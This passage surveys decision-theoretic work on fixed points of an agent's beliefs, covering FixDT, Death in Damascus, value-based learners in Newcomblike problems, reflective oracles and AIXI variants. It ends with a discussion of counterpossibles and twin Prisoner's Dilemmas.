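The fixed points 0 and 1 attract nearby beliefs. The fixed point ½ repels them, because each step near ½ multiplies a belief's distance from it by about 1.5. A robot that starts with a belief of 0.4 ends with its motor off and earns nothing, although a fixed point worth $10 exists.

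This kind of instability also makes an agent hard to predict. If a predictor took the robot's starting belief to be 0.501 when it was 0.499, they would expect the motor to end up on, but it would end up off. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), an analysis of Newcomb's problem, doubts that near-perfect simulation is a reasonable assumption when decisions are unstable, because deliberation could amplify the tiniest inaccuracy.

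Philosophers have used step-by-step revision to work out what CDT recommends in Death in Damascus. In a model that Brian Skyrms developed in 1990, an agent evaluates her actions, adjusts her belief about what she will do, and evaluates them again. James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius both build on it. If she is 90% sure she will stay, fleeing looks $799 better. She considers herself rational, so this result is evidence that she will flee, and so also evidence about where Death is. She revises her belief and recalculates until it stops changing.

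Whether she converges to the fixed point depends on how far she moves at each step. Suppose she lowers her probability of staying by 1/4000 for every dollar by which fleeing looks better, and raises it at the same rate when staying looks better. Starting from 0.9, her probability goes to 0.700, 0.600 and 0.550, and approaches the fixed point at 0.5005. If she moves by 1/1000 per dollar instead, it alternates between 0.9 and 0.101 forever.

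At the fixed point, she still has to act. Joyce permits her to choose either city. Arntzenius thinks CDT tells her only what to believe. *Cheating Death in Damascus* rejects this position, arguing that a decision theory should guide action.

### Learning which fixed points exist

A FixDT agent can search for fixed points only if she knows *b*, and she never observes what *b* returns. She sees whether the motor turned on, not the probability that it would. Suppose the robot gives equal weight to the true map and to a false one, *p*/2, that halves every belief. Its overall map is the average of the two:

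$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(3p^2 - 2p^3\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{p}{2}$$

The only fixed point of this average is 0. At 0, both maps correctly predict that the motor will stay off, so the robot gets no evidence against the false map. The overall map would have another fixed point only if the robot gave the true map at least 80% of the weight. Selecting the best fixed point therefore does not help an agent whose beliefs rule out the good ones.

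FixDT's proponents expect agents to be able to learn attracting fixed points but not repelling ones. If an agent's belief is slightly off an attracting fixed point, events turn out closer to that point than she believed, so hypotheses that push her belief towards it do better. Near a repelling fixed point, hypotheses that push her belief away do better.

The proponents point out that an attracting fixed point may be terrible and a repelling one excellent. They imagine a news network whose forecasts of bank runs help to cause them, so that the true number is always about 5% above the forecast. Honest reporters keep raising their forecasts to correct the error, and the runs multiply. A forecast of no runs would be accurate, but after any small error, later forecasts move further from zero. If the executives cut each forecast by 10%, they counteract the rise, but the forecasts are no longer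 honest, and viewers who notice can add the 10% back.

Other writers on the theory disagree about how much this matters. One critic sees nothing wrong with limiting an agent to attracting fixed points, and sketches an agent who faces two devices, one that she controls and one that behaves like a fair coin. She doesn't know which is which, but she can use records of past behaviour to find out, provided that the fixed points she uses to control a device are attracting.

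Another critic thinks she can also find the repelling fixed points. If her map pushes a belief of 0.4 down and a belief of 0.6 up, continuity guarantees a fixed point in between, where she can look for it. A defender of the pessimistic view answers, without proof, that any hypothesis supporting a repelling point earns no reliable reward and so eventually loses influence. The critic replies, also without proof, that once she settles on the point, the hypotheses that deny it predict wrongly and lose influence too.

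### What value-based learners converge to

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) prove results about simpler learners in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. Their agents learn by trial and error in environments that respond to their policy as well as to their actions. The agents are value-based, meaning they estimate a value for each action and favour the actions with the highest estimates.

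The central theorem assumes that, in the limit, the agent takes only actions with the highest estimated value, and that if its policy converges, its estimates become accurate for that policy. Under these assumptions, any policy it converges to is ratifiable. Bell and colleagues also use Kakutani's theorem to prove that a ratifiable policy exists whenever outcomes depend continuously on the policy.

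Their examples show that the existence of a fixed point implies little about how good the policy is. In their Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the box with the same probability with which the agent one-boxes. One-boxing yields 10 if the box is full and 0 if it is empty, while two-boxing yields 15 or 5. In their Death in Damascus, Death foresees only the probability of each choice, and survival is worth 10. In the coordination game, the other player draws an action from the agent's own policy. The players get 2 each if both choose *a*, 1 each if both choose *b*, and nothing otherwise. In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, the opponent also draws from the agent's policy, and the agent values a win at 1, a draw at 0 and a loss at −10.

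| Problem | Ratifiable policies | Expected payoff | Best policy | Expected payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomb's problem | Always two-box | 5 | Always one-box | 10 |
| Death in Damascus | Each city with probability ½ | 5 | The same | 5 |
| Coordination game | Always *a*; always *b*; *a* with probability ⅓ | 2; 1; ⅔ | Always *a* | 2 |
| Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors | Each move with probability ⅓ | −3 | Always the same move | 0 |

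In Newcomb's problem and loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, the only ratifiable policy is the worst one available. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing always appears to be worth 5 more than one-boxing while the policy stays fixed, so a value-based learner that converges ends up two-boxing. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent who plays only rock draws every game, but this policy is not ratifiable because paper looks better against an opponent who always plays rock.

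The theorem does not imply that the agent converges to a policy. A common type of learner takes the best-looking action except for occasional random exploration, which becomes rarer over time. In Death in Damascus, such an agent never mixes evenly between the cities, so it can't converge to the only ratifiable policy. Softmax learners, which give better-looking actions a higher probability, can mix. Bell and colleagues ran them on a version where dying in Aleppo is worth 5, which makes going to Aleppo with probability ⅔ both the best policy and the only ratifiable one. The agents converged reliably as long as their preference for better-looking actions strengthened slowly.

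Slow sharpening does not always make an agent's policy converge. The Repellor Problem has three actions and only one ratifiable policy, an even mixture, but an agent that comes close to this mixture learns to play less evenly. Bell and colleagues prove that its policy almost surely never converges if the agent keeps exploring, updates every action at the same rate, and responds ever more sharply to differences in estimated value. They suspect the same of loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, where their simulated agents kept cycling, but have not proved it.

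Less exploration only weakens the condition. If an agent's estimates are accurate only for actions it keeps trying, the theorem guarantees only that the actions it takes are equally good. Every policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, so one-boxing now qualifies, but so do bad choices, just as they did when the values of unchosen outputs were arbitrary.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026) draws a related distinction between a consistency condition and a convergence target. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy with the highest value is also the fixed point of repeated improvement. This does not hold in games, and the paper calls a Nash equilibrium a good consistency condition but a bad target for learning.

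Bell and colleagues mention a different approach, in which an agent learns the value of whole policies. Earlier work showed that such agents converge to the best policy they consider. They avoid the bad fixed points because they compare policies directly, as the definition of an optimal policy requires.

### Reflective oracles

If two agents each decide by simulating the other, neither finishes. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this with an imaginary device called an oracle. A program can use the oracle to check whether another program, or itself, returns 1 with a probability above some threshold. The oracle must answer correctly unless the probability equals the threshold, in which case it may answer at random.

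The oracle's random answers handle programs designed to contradict it. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program returns 1 more than half the time, then returns 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program returns 1 exactly half the time, so either answer is allowed.

The agent *A* in their construction has to satisfy an equation much like equation (4), though it is a CDT agent:

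$$A() = \operatorname*{argmax}_{a}\; \mathbb{E}\left[u\left(W_A(a)\right)\right]$$

*W*ₐ(*a*) stands for the world with the agent's action replaced by *a* (the subscript is the agent, not the action). That world may contain other agents who consult the oracle about *A*, so what *A* does can affect the right side. To choose between actions 0 and 1, the agent asks the oracle about a program that returns 1 with probability

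$$\frac{u(W_A(1)) - u(W_A(0)) + 1}{2}$$

where utilities lie between 0 and 1. This is above ½ exactly when action 1 is better on average. If action 0 is worth 1 and action 1 is worth 0.75, the probability is 0.375, and the agent takes action 0.

Fallenstein and colleagues use a generalisation of Kakutani's theorem to prove that an oracle meeting all these requirements exists. Agents who use it play a Nash equilibrium. They also prove that every Nash equilibrium is produced by some reflective oracle, so reflectivity does not determine which equilibrium the agents play. In the coordination game, one oracle leads both players to choose *a* and earn 2, while another leads both to choose *b* and earn 1, and neither oracle ever gives a wrong answer.

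An oracle's answers are even less constrained for programs that may never finish. Suppose a program returns 1 with probability 0.3, returns 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The definition in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) allows an oracle to treat the probability of 1 as any number from 0.3 to 0.5.

The 2015 proof does not show how to find an oracle, but *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) gives an algorithm that builds one in the limit. The algorithm extends a partial oracle step by step, checks each extension, and backtracks when none works. The partial oracles get arbitrarily close to a reflective oracle, but in general a user can't tell how close any of them is. The algorithm does not check whether the oracle leads to good outcomes.

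*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends these results to agents who learn about one another over an endless game. If the players know the game and repeat it, their play comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium. If they don't know the game, they can still achieve this by Thompson sampling, which means drawing a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acting on it for a while. The theorems don't determine which equilibrium the players approach, or guarantee that it is a good one. They also require every player to use the same oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues call critical.

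Wyeth and colleagues also consider Self-AIXI, an agent that is unsure of its own policy. It is a variant of AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. Self-AIXI chooses each action by estimating what will happen if it then behaves as it expects to, much as an agent using equation (4) relies on beliefs about her other outputs. Wyeth and colleagues prove that, with a reflective oracle, the agent's own policy can be among those it considers possible. It is still unknown whether the agent approaches the best policy, because the earlier argument that it does relies on a condition that nobody has shown to hold for any class of policies and environments.

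*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* contains another existence theorem, for a predictor whose hypotheses include universes with agents that use the same predictor. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the reflective-oracle version of AIXI as an excellent approach to agents that are part of their world, mainly because an algorithm can approximate it. According to the paper, the approach's main limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computation.

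### Counterpossibles inside the map *b*

FixDT may seem to avoid counterpossibles, because the agent compares only belief states that would be accurate if she adopted them. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem she does whatever she is certain of doing. Certainty of one-boxing is then a fixed point worth $990,000, and certainty of two-boxing is another, worth $11,000. She evaluates each action in a belief state where she is certain of taking it, so she never has to condition on something she gives probability 0.

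But *b* also has to describe the states she doesn't settle on. If her selection rule is a fixed function of *b* and her utilities, it returns only one *p*. For any other *p*, *b*(*p*) then describes what would happen if the function returned that *p*, which it doesn't.

This is harmless for the robot's motor, because an engineer can set the robot's belief by hand and record what the motor does, so the map describes an ordinary causal link. FixDT's proponents admit that the idea of a true *b* is "metaphysically questionable" in general. They suggest reading it either as a causal relation between beliefs and the world or as a record of how often events happen when the agent assigns them a certain probability.

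Neither suggestion is enough for a twin who independently uses the same rule. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets $2 for mutual cooperation and $1 for mutual defection. On a "matching" map, the twin makes the same move as the agent in every state, while on a "defecting" map, the twin defects in every state.

| She is certain that she will | Matching map | Defecting map |
| --- | --- | --- |
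| Cooperate | $2 | $0 |
| Defect | $1 | $1 |

Twins who share the matching map both cooperate, and twins who share the defecting map both defect. In each case, the agent's belief about her twin is accurate, and she sees nothing that counts against her map. The two maps differ only in what the twin would do if the agent settled on cooperating, which the arrow in FDT's graph specifies.

Commenters on *On decision-prediction fixed points* disagree about whether such questions make sense for an agent who already knows for certain what she will do. One says he can ask what would happen if a chess program chose a different move, even when he knows which move it will choose. The post's author answers that for a reasoner who knew every logical consequence, the supposition would be inconsistent and everything would follow from it, so counterfactuals require some uncertainty. That uncertainty could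 let an agent consider both maps while she deliberates, but it would not determine which one she should use.

She could also treat settling on another *p* as an ordinary possibility by supposing that she had used a different selection rule. Schwarz observes that Yudkowsky and Soares rule this out for FDT by assuming that the agent is certain she follows FDT and remains certain under every supposition. A FixDT agent could drop the corresponding assumption. But under that supposition the twin would still use the old rule, so she could no longer justify the matching map, and defecting would look better whatever the twin does.
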